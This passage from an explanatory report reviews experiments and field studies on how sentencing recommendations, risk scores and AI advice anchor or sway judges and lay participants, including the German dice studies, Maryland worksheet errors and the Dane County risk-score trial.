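Courts rarely record a judge's first view, but an experiment can measure the influence of a number without it, at least for judges as a group. The experimenter gives every judge the same file, shows half of them a low number and the other half a high one, and compares the sentences. Chance decides who sees which number, so the two halves should start from the same average first view. The gap between their sentences then gives the weight on the number:

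average weight = (average sentence after high number − average sentence after low number) / (high number − low number)

This follows from the weight-on-advice formula if judges give high and low numbers the same weight. For example, when the numbers are three and nine months and the sentences average five and seven months respectively, the weight is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Psychologists have run experiments like this on German judges and lawyers since at least 2001. In some of them the number had nothing to do with the case, so giving it any weight was a mistake.

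### Why a number might move a judge

Suppose a judge would have given a burglar 20 months, but sees a recommendation of 30 and gives 24. Psychologists have several explanations for the extra four months, and each leads to different expectations about sentencing software.

In *Blind or Biased?*, a review of courtroom experiments, Englich (2006) favours *selective recall* as the explanation for anchoring. To decide whether 30 months could be right, the judge looks for facts that would justify it, such as a child asleep upstairs during the burglary. Those facts then come to mind most easily when she settles on a term. If this is how anchoring works, her written reasons will look sound, because every fact in them is true. A warning that the program is unreliable won't help much, since she believes she is relying on the file.

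Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as *insufficient adjustment*. On this account, a judge starts from the recommendation, moves towards a sentence that seems right, and stops at the first one she finds acceptable. If she would accept anything from 18 to 24 months, a recommendation of 30 leads her to 24 and one of 12 leads her to 18. She would leave any recommendation already in that range, such as 20, unchanged. Englich thinks this explanation applies only when people come up with the starting point themselves and find it unacceptable, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, a recent paper, reports no evidence of such one-way adjustment.

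The judge may also treat the number as *information*, an informed hint about the usual sentence for such burglaries. In that case the recommendation should influence her more when she trusts the program, and not at all when she learns that a clerk entered the wrong facts. This is the only explanation under which moving to 24 could be reasonable.

Finally, the number may distort the judge's sense of the scale. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon found that people gave a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just estimated a raccoon's weight, although their estimates of the giraffe's height did not change. Likewise, a recommendation of 30 months could make 20 months seem short to a judge without making the judge think worse of the burglar. The effect would then depend on both the figure and how the program displays it.

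### Numbers from a journalist and a pair of dice

Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested the effect of deliberately irrelevant numbers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment, legal professionals read a rape case, and a journalist then asked some of them whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and others whether it would be higher or lower than three.

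The participants in another experiment were judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence.

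Some participants might not have believed the number was random, so in a further experiment junior lawyers rolled dice to produce the demand and wrote it on the form themselves. The experimenters had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine.

| Source of the number | Participants | Numbers, in months | Average sentences, in months | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | 42 | 12 and 36 | 25 and 33 | 0.33 |
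| Demand labelled random | 39 | 3 and 9 | 4 and 6 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 52 | 3 and 9 | 5.3 and 7.8 | 0.42 |

Of the lawyers who rolled the dice, 79% said afterwards that the result was not relevant to their sentence. Englich suggests that some of the other 21% may have realised that it had influenced them.

If participants had treated the number only as information, the dice should have had no effect. The three psychologists tested another explanation, selective recall, by repeating the dice procedure and having participants sort words from the case into incriminating and exculpatory ones as fast as they could. Those who had rolled the high number recognised the incriminating words much faster than those who had rolled the low one. The number had changed which facts came readily to mind, as the theory predicts, but this does not prove that the change produced the longer sentences.

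Across the German experiments, anchors shifted the sentences of experienced criminal lawyers as much as those of novices. The only difference was that the experienced lawyers felt surer of their sentences. In Kota Kinabalu, Hamid Ismail worried that young magistrates would follow the program, but if anchoring is the cause, their senior colleagues are just as exposed.

These experiments may have exaggerated the effect because participants had to compare the number with the right sentence before they passed one. A judge in an ordinary trial doesn't have to do that with every number she hears. In an earlier experiment by Englich, a heckler in the courtroom shouted a sentence at the judge. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites that work as evidence that the effect can disappear when nobody asks for the comparison.

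Courts that use recommended sentences often ask for an assessment of the recommended figure. A Chinese judge must consider whether the prosecutor's figure is "obviously improper", which is close to the laboratory task of marking a figure too low, too high or just right. The magistrate in Kota Kinabalu invited both lawyers to comment on the program's figure. In this respect, the laboratory procedure resembles a court with sentencing software more than a traditional trial.

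### Sitting judges in North America

Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie, two law professors and a federal magistrate judge, have spent years giving hypothetical cases to judges at training conferences. More than 600 trial judges from three countries took part in the studies in Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*

In one experiment, 135 judges at a conference in Denver read about a man who stabbed another customer to death in a bar after hearing that the victim had slept with his fiancée. Half the forms asked for a sentence in years and half in months. The 71 judges who answered in years gave 9.7 years on average, while the 60 who answered in months gave 66.4 months, or about five and a half years. Only one of those 60 gave a sentence of more than twelve and a half years, while about a quarter of the judges who answered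 in years gave one at least that long.

No one had suggested a sentence to either group, so this result is better evidence for a distorted scale than for selective recall. It also means that a developer's choice between "30 months" and "2.5 years" may affect the sentence a judge gives. However, the case left judges unusually free, because the form told them to ignore the maximum in their own jurisdiction and gave them no guidelines. Rachlinski and colleagues also suspect that judges get used to whichever unit their courts use.

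The same researchers had earlier found large effects on damages. Federal magistrate judges awarded a badly injured plaintiff $1,249,000 on average. Other magistrate judges first had to rule on a hopeless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. Nearly all rejected it, but they awarded $882,000 on average. In a discrimination case, administrative law judges awarded a median of $6,250 for mental anguish. The median was $50,000 if the plaintiff mentioned that someone on a court TV show had received $415,300.

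Rachlinski and colleagues concede that most of these numbers might have been informative. For example, a defendant who files such a motion may really think the injury is minor. A nightclub's name is less likely to be informative. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes an experiment in which municipal judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada set a fine for a nightclub that broke noise rules. On identical facts, they set higher fines for "Club 11,866" than for "Club 58".

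### When the judge hears two numbers

A judge in a real trial usually hears from both sides, and Englich and colleagues suspected that the prosecution gains from speaking first, partly because its demand also affects the defence. They showed defence lawyers a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months for the same alleged rape, and those who saw the 34-month demand asked for longer sentences for their own client. None reported trying to move closer to the prosecutor. In a later experiment on the shoplifting case, the prosecutor's demand had no effect on the sentence if the defence had named its figure first.

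Imhoff and Nickolaus put the question of order to a larger test. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the theory that happens to fit the data, and recruited 475 German students from advanced criminal law lectures. Each student read a manslaughter file with police, medical and witness reports, the defendant's statement and criminal record, and both closing speeches. The students then passed sentence without first having to rate either demand. These are their average sentences, in months:

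| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence when prosecution spoke first | Sentence when defence spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Sentences rose by 13 to 15 months when the prosecution asked for 48 months more, and fell by 17 to 18 months when the defence asked for 48 months less. A regression on all the data gives a weight of 0.29 for the prosecution's demand and 0.37 for the defence's. The order of the speeches made no detectable difference. Students could turn back to the earlier demand, which might have hidden an effect of order, but German judges take notes and can also look back at it.

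If this carries over to sentencing software, a defence lawyer can offset the program's recommendation by naming a lower number, even after the judge has seen the recommendation. In Kota Kinabalu, Ismail asked for a good-behaviour bond, so the only number of months in the reported exchange came from the program. Imhoff and Nickolaus raise the same problem with demands for acquittal, which give the judge no low figure to set against the prosecutor's. In a Chinese plea case, there is no second number because the defendant has normally signed the prosecutor's proposal.

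A number may influence a sentence more than good arguments do. Englich and a colleague varied the strength of the defence's arguments in the shoplifting case. Participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones, but the prosecutor's figure affected their sentences and the strength of the arguments did not. The Malaysian program's failure to give reasons may therefore do little to weaken its effect.

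The students' average weights also hide differences between individuals. Sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. When the prosecution spoke first, the standard deviation was 14 months for demands 30 months apart and 31 months for demands 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the high demand and others the low one, rather than all settling near the middle.

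### The pooled effect and its weak points

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measured each effect as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The combined effect was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73) between people who saw a number and people who saw none, and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) between people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one. If the answers follow a bell curve, 0.91 means that a random member of the high-number group would give a larger figure than a random member of the low-number group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the number had no effect.

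That effect is large, but it is not an estimate for judges passing sentence. Only 2,177 of the participants had legal training, including 244 law students, and many of the studies concerned damages, which often have no upper limit. Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results were left unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

Single experiments are much less certain. For the dice study, the figures in the meta-analysis imply an effect between about 0.2 and 1.4. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis across all fields, covers 2,601 results and gives an overall effect of 0.825, which remains large after correction for publication bias. But it also reports that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is random, and is smaller when people have an incentive to be accurate. Because its number came from a dice roll, the most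 famous demonstration of anchoring in law is also one of the less secure.

Unlike a random number, a recommended sentence addresses the question the judge has to answer, and it usually falls within the plausible range. In an experiment by Andreas Glöckner and Englich that Bystranowski and colleagues include, the difference between the high-number and low-number groups was 0.74 when the number was irrelevant and 1.49 when it was relevant, with 44 participants in each comparison. Doubts about the effect of random numbers are therefore little reassurance about sentencing software.

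They do make the result harder to judge, because a relevant number deserves some weight. Suppose that there is a right sentence, and that the judge's first view and the program's figure each miss it by an independent random error. The standard formula for combining two such estimates gives the ideal weight on the program:

ideal weight = judge's error² / (judge's error² + program's error²)

If the judge and the program both typically miss by six months, the judge should give the program's number a weight of 0.5. If the program typically misses by twelve months and the judge still by six, the ideal weight falls to 36 / (36 + 144), or 0.2. The law students' weight of about 0.3 on the prosecution's demand could therefore be sensible, but the weight of 0.42 on a roll of the dice could not, because dice carry no information about the case.

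For software, then, whether judges move towards a good recommendation matters less than whether they move just as far towards a bad one. The German experiments suggest that part of the anchoring effect doesn't depend on the quality of the number. They cannot show how large that part is in a real case, where the judge has met the defendant and an appeal court may read the judge's reasons.

### Wrong numbers in Maryland's courts

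Clerical mistakes in Maryland's circuit courts provided a test of anchoring on real sentences. Under the state's advisory sentencing guidelines, someone involved in the case fills in a worksheet about the offence and the defendant, works out the recommended sentence, and passes the worksheet to the judge. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, checked these worksheets for recommendations that did not match the facts on the form, and found such errors in about one in ten.

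Imagine two robbery cases whose facts call for a sentence of five to ten years. One worksheet gives that range, but the other gives three to eight because of an addition error. A judge who decides from the facts, or who checks the sum, will treat the two cases alike. If defendants with the mistaken range regularly get shorter sentences than defendants with the correct one, the range itself has influenced the judges.

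An error in a sentencing recommendation provides a counterfactual test that court records normally can't. The error separates the recommendation from the facts, so if the sentence follows it, we can't explain the match by saying the judge would have reached the same sentence from the facts alone. Such an error also closely resembles a data-entry mistake in sentencing software.

Bushway and colleagues found that the recommendations directly affected sentences for drug and violent crimes, although judges were free to ignore them. In violent cases, judges readily followed recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. The researchers found no such difference for drug and property offences, which are simpler and more common.

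The method depends on the errors being accidental. If a prosecutor had deliberately lowered a range to honour a plea bargain, the judge might have given a short sentence because of the bargain rather than the worksheet. Bushway and colleagues conclude that the errors were accidental, since error rates were lower for common types of offence and for people who filled in more worksheets. Even so, a few plea bargains disguised as errors among the violent cases would help produce the asymmetry they found.

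Several objections to the laboratory work don't apply to this study, because the judges were sentencing real defendants and had the lawyers' arguments before them. Much of the argument that a recommendation deserves weight doesn't apply either. Maryland's judges had good reason to trust the guidelines in general, but the mistaken part of a range contained no information about the case, and the facts needed to correct it were on the form.

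The study leaves open why the judges followed the errors. Simple anchoring should raise sentences as readily as it lowers them, but this did not happen in violent cases. Some judges may have already preferred a lenient sentence and welcomed official support for it. Others may not have checked the arithmetic, which is closer to automation bias than to anchoring. These explanations call for different remedies. Having judges record a first view before they see the recommendation would limit anchoring, while an automatic check of the worksheet would prevent the arithmetical errors but not reduce anchoring.

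Maryland's worksheets also differ from software in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. People filled in the worksheets, and judges know that people make mistakes. Experiments with machine advice test whether that matters. A judge who suspected an error could also recalculate a worksheet by hand, which she can't do with the output of a statistical model trained on thousands of judgments. If software recommended a sentence that was a year too high, the error might be harder to spot, and judges might not discount the recommendation as Maryland's judges did.

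The errors affected time in prison less than they affected the sentences judges announced. Bushway and colleagues estimate that the guidelines' net effect on time served was small, because parole boards offset most of their remaining influence. That protection depends on a later decision-maker who can depart from the judge's figure. A shoplifter sentenced to nine months instead of six might finish the term before any such review.

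## Advice from a machine: experiments on automation bias

Maryland judges sometimes followed other people's mistakes. To test whether people also follow a computer's mistakes, researchers give participants a case and advice that appears to come from a program, and make some of the advice wrong. The results seem to conflict, since wrong advice nearly halved the share of correct judgments in one experiment, while advice changed only about one answer in thirteen in another.

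### Wrong advice before or after a verdict

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 150 people in Spain, recruited through an online platform. Each read about a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass, with seven witness statements per case. The seven statements in a case all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and nobody told the participants how often it erred.

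Participants were randomly split into two groups. The first group of 76 saw the AI's rating above two buttons marked "confirm" and "modify", then gave their own final judgment (high, medium or low probability of guilt) on a screen without the rating. The other 74 gave their own judgment before seeing the rating and the two buttons.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, used nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements and let participants give their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for the cases in which the AI was wrong:

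| Measure | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Experiment 1: correct at the "confirm or modify" screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Experiment 2: rating of guilt when witnesses pointed to innocence | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| Experiment 2: rating of guilt when witnesses pointed to guilt | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| Experiment 2: correct in all three cases at the "confirm or modify" screen | 29.5% | 31.3% |

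The second group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating for that case, so the gap between 36.8% and 66.2% shows how wrong advice affects a person's judgment, even after it is no longer on the screen. In the first experiment, correct advice helped about as much as wrong advice hurt. Of those who saw it first, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not seen it. In the second experiment, correct advice made no significant difference, but wrong advice still made judgments worse.

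In the second experiment, participants gave the AI's wrong rating a weight of roughly 0.12, if "high" counts as 100 and "low" as 0. German lawyers gave irrelevant numbers a weight of 0.3 to 0.4, but they were choosing a sentence, and a case file doesn't determine a single right one. In the second experiment the witnesses left little room for doubt, yet the AI's rating still shifted judgments by nine or ten points.

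### The "confirm or modify" screen

Agudo and colleagues copied the two buttons from real software. They report that systems in public offices usually show their assessment first, and the official then validates or changes it without stating their own view. RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, works this way. The group that saw the rating first followed the same sequence, and when the AI was wrong, only about a third of them gave the right answer at that screen. Nearly twice as many people got the same case right when they judged it unaided.

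The experiments give only limited support for having officials record their own view first. When the second group saw the wrong rating after judging the case, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. That is not significantly better than the 34.2% of the group that saw the rating first, and in the second experiment the two groups were almost equally accurate. Wu and Lin propose that Chinese judges form an opinion before consulting AI. This would show how much judges change their opinions afterward, but these results give little reason to expect that it would prevent the change.

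Agudo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a different arrangement in which the human decides, the AI gives a second opinion to catch errors, and a third person or a committee examines any disagreement. In a court, this would resemble a deviation alert that goes to someone other than the judge's superior.

Only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment (16.7%) accepted the wrong rating outright, 15 in the group that saw it first and 10 in the other. Most of the remaining errors came from people who chose "medium" (35 in the first group and 32 in the second). The advice seldom led participants to believe that an apparently innocent defendant was guilty, but it often left them unsure.

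### Advice that changed few answers

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that people changed their answers much less. They showed 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a program's prediction, with a reminder that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again with their first answer still in view.

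Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, after seeing the program's advice. This figure understates their reliance on the program, because 71.7% of their first answers already agreed with it. Agreement rose to 77.3% after the advice, so the formula for disputed cases gives (77.3 − 71.7) / (100 − 71.7), or about 20%. That estimate is slightly too low, because it subtracts the 50 cases in which participants moved away from the advice. Counted directly, participants switched to the program's answer in 340 of 1,458 disputes, or 23%.

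The researchers also report that participants were more likely to follow a prediction that the defendant would not reoffend, but their counts suggest the opposite for cases where participants first disagreed with the program. Of the 1,149 first answers that disagreed with a prediction of no new crime, at most 23% changed. Of the 309 that disagreed with a prediction of a new crime, at least 26% changed. More answers moved towards leniency because more had started out harsher than the program. The difference matters for bail, where giving way to a prediction of crime can put someone in jail.

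The participants relied only weakly on the advice, and they were not good at judging when to follow it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% before they saw it to 61.6% afterwards. They would have reached 68% by copying the program every time.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen published two similar experiments in the same year. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reviews this work and reports that risk scores generally improved accuracy slightly or not at all. Green and Chen also found that seeing a score raised participants' risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce this difference in their own experiment, but if it occurred in court, an average measure of judges' reliance on scores would hide unequal treatment.

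### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the Florida participants answered before they saw any advice. Green and Chen found that people predicted most accurately when they gave their own estimate first and then saw the score. Fogliato and colleagues also tested the effect of order, with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk who assessed offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Accuracy was nearly identical in both orders. The people who answered first ended up closer to the program's estimate than those who had seen it from the start, the opposite of what anchoring would produce. They may not have been very committed to their first answers, since the median time per case was ten seconds.

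Telling people how accurate a program is might also affect how much they rely on it. The Florida participants read in every case that the program was wrong for about a third of defendants. The Spanish participants used a system that was wrong equally often, but they didn't know this. Agudo and colleagues think the warning probably kept reliance low among the Florida participants. A later experiment on written warnings, described below, casts doubt on this explanation, because telling people about low accuracy made essentially no difference.

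Feedback can't explain the gap, since neither the Spanish participants nor the original Florida group learned whether their answers were right. In a second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after each case what the defendant had really done. This did not change their reliance on the advice, even when the early advice was mostly wrong. But each version had only 20 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

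The answer format explains more of the difference. The Florida participants could only say yes or no. Someone who thinks a defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending, and lowers this to 60% after seeing the advice, still answers yes, so the advice appears to have had no effect. Fogliato and colleagues asked for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction. Participants moved their percentages substantially towards the program's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions to match. In Spain, the "medium" option revealed similar partial shifts.

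The two sets of results are fairly close if one counts only complete changes of mind. Of the Spanish participants, 17% accepted a wrong rating, and in Florida participants accepted the advice in 23% of disputes. The comparison is loose because the Florida advice was often right, but it suggests that advice from a machine shifts estimates more readily than it reverses verdicts. A prison term is an estimate on a scale, so a partial shift means extra months, while the same shift would often leave a bail decision unchanged.

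Paying participants to agree with the program had a clearer effect than giving them feedback. In a third study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants for correct predictions, which had no effect on how they used the advice. Others earned ten pence whenever they agreed with the program and risked a loss if they departed from it and were wrong. This second group changed their answers about 14% to 16% of the time, roughly twice the original rate. Judges aren't paid to agree with a program, but some Chinese judges must explain themselves in writing to the court's leadership when they disagree with it.

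### Do written warnings help?

Courts have mostly tried to limit judges' reliance on these tools by telling them about the tools' weaknesses. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to see scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, only with a written warning. The warning must state, among other things, that the developer keeps its method secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

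Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's remedy in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. The 878 participants, American laypeople with jury experience, considered fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not whether they granted bail. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

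The experiment ruled out several simple explanations for the warnings' failure. Plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did adding that the program's predictions were not very accurate. The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the program's prediction without first deciding for themselves, or when the experiment included more defendants charged with violent crimes.

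Only a much stronger treatment, which combined feedback, payment for accuracy and prominent graphical warnings, made participants follow the advice less often. Unfortunately, the drop came more from cases in which the advice was closer to the truth. A warning that a tool is often wrong does not help the reader tell when it is wrong. For instance, a general caution about a sentencing program would not reveal a mistyped drug weight.

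### Showing people the program's bias

An explanation attached to each case could in principle work better than a general warning. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers had invented both the recommendations and the charts.

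Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that half were right and half were wrong, regardless of the candidate's race or sex. The advice was thus no better than chance, and someone who ignored it would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. By the formula for disputed cases, participants gave way to the AI in about 18% of disagreements without the chart and 13% with it.

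Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white ones was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with AI and 11.1 with the chart. But chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. A person who is right 60% of the time for candidates of either race would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers of decisions harmless, but the decline they report is close to what chance alone would produce.

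### A person's advice and a machine's

People may give the same recommendation more or less weight depending on who they think made it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included numerical estimates and forecasts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which "statistical" advice had a much smaller effect than advice supposedly from a human.

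The largest test for criminal cases comes from Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help to decide the sentence. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. Each participant read about a murder and chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). A judge and an AI always disagreed, with one assigned at random to recommend prison and the other a suspended sentence.

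The researchers expected people to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy. In the first experiment, some participants read about a woman who had killed her violent husband, and others about a woman who had killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. In the second, they read about either a son who had killed his dying mother as she wished, or a son who had killed his mother because she was pressing him to leave the house. Sympathetic facts lowered the average sentence from 5.2 to 3.4 in the first experiment and from 6.0 to 3.6 in the second. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference.

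This doesn't show that participants relied heavily on the AI, because swapping the recommendations would change nothing whether they gave the judge and the AI a weight of 0.4 each or ignored both. Distinguishing these possibilities would have required a group that received no recommendations, and there was none. Watamura and colleagues also excluded more than half of their participants for failing a check on whether they had read the case, leaving 787 and 860. The results suggest that lay people give neither a machine nor a judge more authority when the two openly disagree, but a judge working alone with sentencing software doesn't see such a disagreement.

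### Polished answers from chatbots

The experiments so far used a score, a rating or a one-line recommendation, whereas a language model also supplies an argument. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate reasoning. *The art of judging in the era of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) describes their three preregistered experiments, in which access to AI substantially improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even after wrong advice.

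That last result is a problem for any safeguard that relies on judges to notice their own doubts. But in Florida, advice that contradicted a participant's first answer lowered their confidence. The difference may come from the format, since a chatbot's explanation can address objections that a bare prediction leaves unanswered. It may also come from the tasks, which did not involve sentencing.

Schwartz, a judge, raises a problem that none of these experiments can detect. The law often allows several outcomes, and an accurate, well-argued analysis may make one of them look inevitable. She calls this *discretion flattening*. Experiments on automation bias measure errors, so they need a known right answer, such as whether a defendant reoffended. If 18 and 24 months are both defensible, a judge who switches from one to the other because of a program has made no error that these experiments would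 measure.

### The missing experiment with judges

No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges an AI-proposed sentence or an AI-drafted judgment and varied what it recommended. Controlled research with judges has studied risk scores instead. The best-known example is a randomised trial of judges' use of a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Even a trial in a real court needs careful reading, because a judge's response to a score can depend on the design of the trial, an effect that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) models. For example, a judge who sees scores in nearly every case might use them differently from one who sees them occasionally.

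The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases that human judges had already decided in an experiment, along with all the materials a judge would use. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. A researcher could give new judges the same materials with a draft judgment attached, and randomize the draft's outcome.

The same work gives a reason not to substitute students or volunteers for judges. The model applied the law strictly, much as a group of students did, while the judges differed. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing research in which professionals behaved similarly, and the German anchoring experiments also found little difference between novices and experts. This similarity may hold for how a number influences an estimate, but it's less likely to hold for the decision to overrule a program,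 because a judge can draw on legal training and years of similar cases.

Most participants in these experiments also had only a small payment at stake. They had no docket to clear, no reputation among colleagues to protect and no appeal court above them. A full docket should make a ready answer more tempting. The prospect of an appeal could make a judge check the program more carefully, or could make agreeing with it seem safer. Albright (2025) finds evidence that agreement can seem safer, in a study of bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, apparently because judges expected less blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime.

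## Risk scores in working courts: how often judges follow and override them

Albright's bail judges were deciding real cases, unlike the volunteers in most experiments on machine advice. In other studies of working judges, the judges often overrode risk scores, and the scores changed their decisions only modestly. These results are the strongest evidence that judges don't simply defer to a machine. Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly contradicted a risk tool in only 3.2% of cases, but they were probably confirming a risk level rather than deciding anyone's release.

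### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for felony sentencing, with a recommendation that low-risk offenders receive an alternative to jail, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, relies heavily on their results.

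Once judges had the scores, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. A general trend towards severity or leniency would have moved both groups the same way, so the scores probably caused the shift. Reoffending did not clearly fall, though, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If judges had come to follow the scores out of habit instead of thinking for themselves, the scores' influence should have grown.

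Judges also resisted the scores on principle. Youth counts heavily towards a high score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. Virginia's judges continued to be lenient with young defendants even when their scores were high. The score only predicts reoffending, while a sentence also has to reflect blame, so a judge could understand the tool and still depart from it.

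Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been locked up, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Defendants under 23 would have fared worse relative to older ones. They assumed that the people judges had jailed would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had jailed people who were dangerous in ways the score didn't measure, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation showed.

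*AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a Tulane University press release, describes another study of the Virginia tool, based on more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. Judges still jailed some offenders for whom the tool recommended an alternative.

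They did so more often when the offender was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative punishment, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac likewise found that departures from the recommendation tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences. Yet they found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities statewide, although in the courts that seemed to use it most, Black defendants' sentences rose relative to other defendants'. These findings are compatible because judges may have treated Black defendants more harshly before they had a score to override.

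Yi-Jen Ho, who led the Tulane study, also concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative punishment and the judge agreed, compared with 25.71% when the tool recommended one but the judge chose jail. Jail could have made offenders more likely to reoffend, or judges could have correctly identified risks that the tool missed. For example, a judge might jail a low-scoring thief because he plans to move back in with the friends he steals with, which the score doesn't take into account. The two percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

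### The trial in Dane County

A court can avoid such problems by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which means release without a deposit.

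According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the trial, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and local ties.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. The researchers knew the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not know it. The percentages below come from their counts.

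| Outcome | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

According to the trial's counts, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of the time when the judge had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that is the rate of agreement when judges had not seen them.

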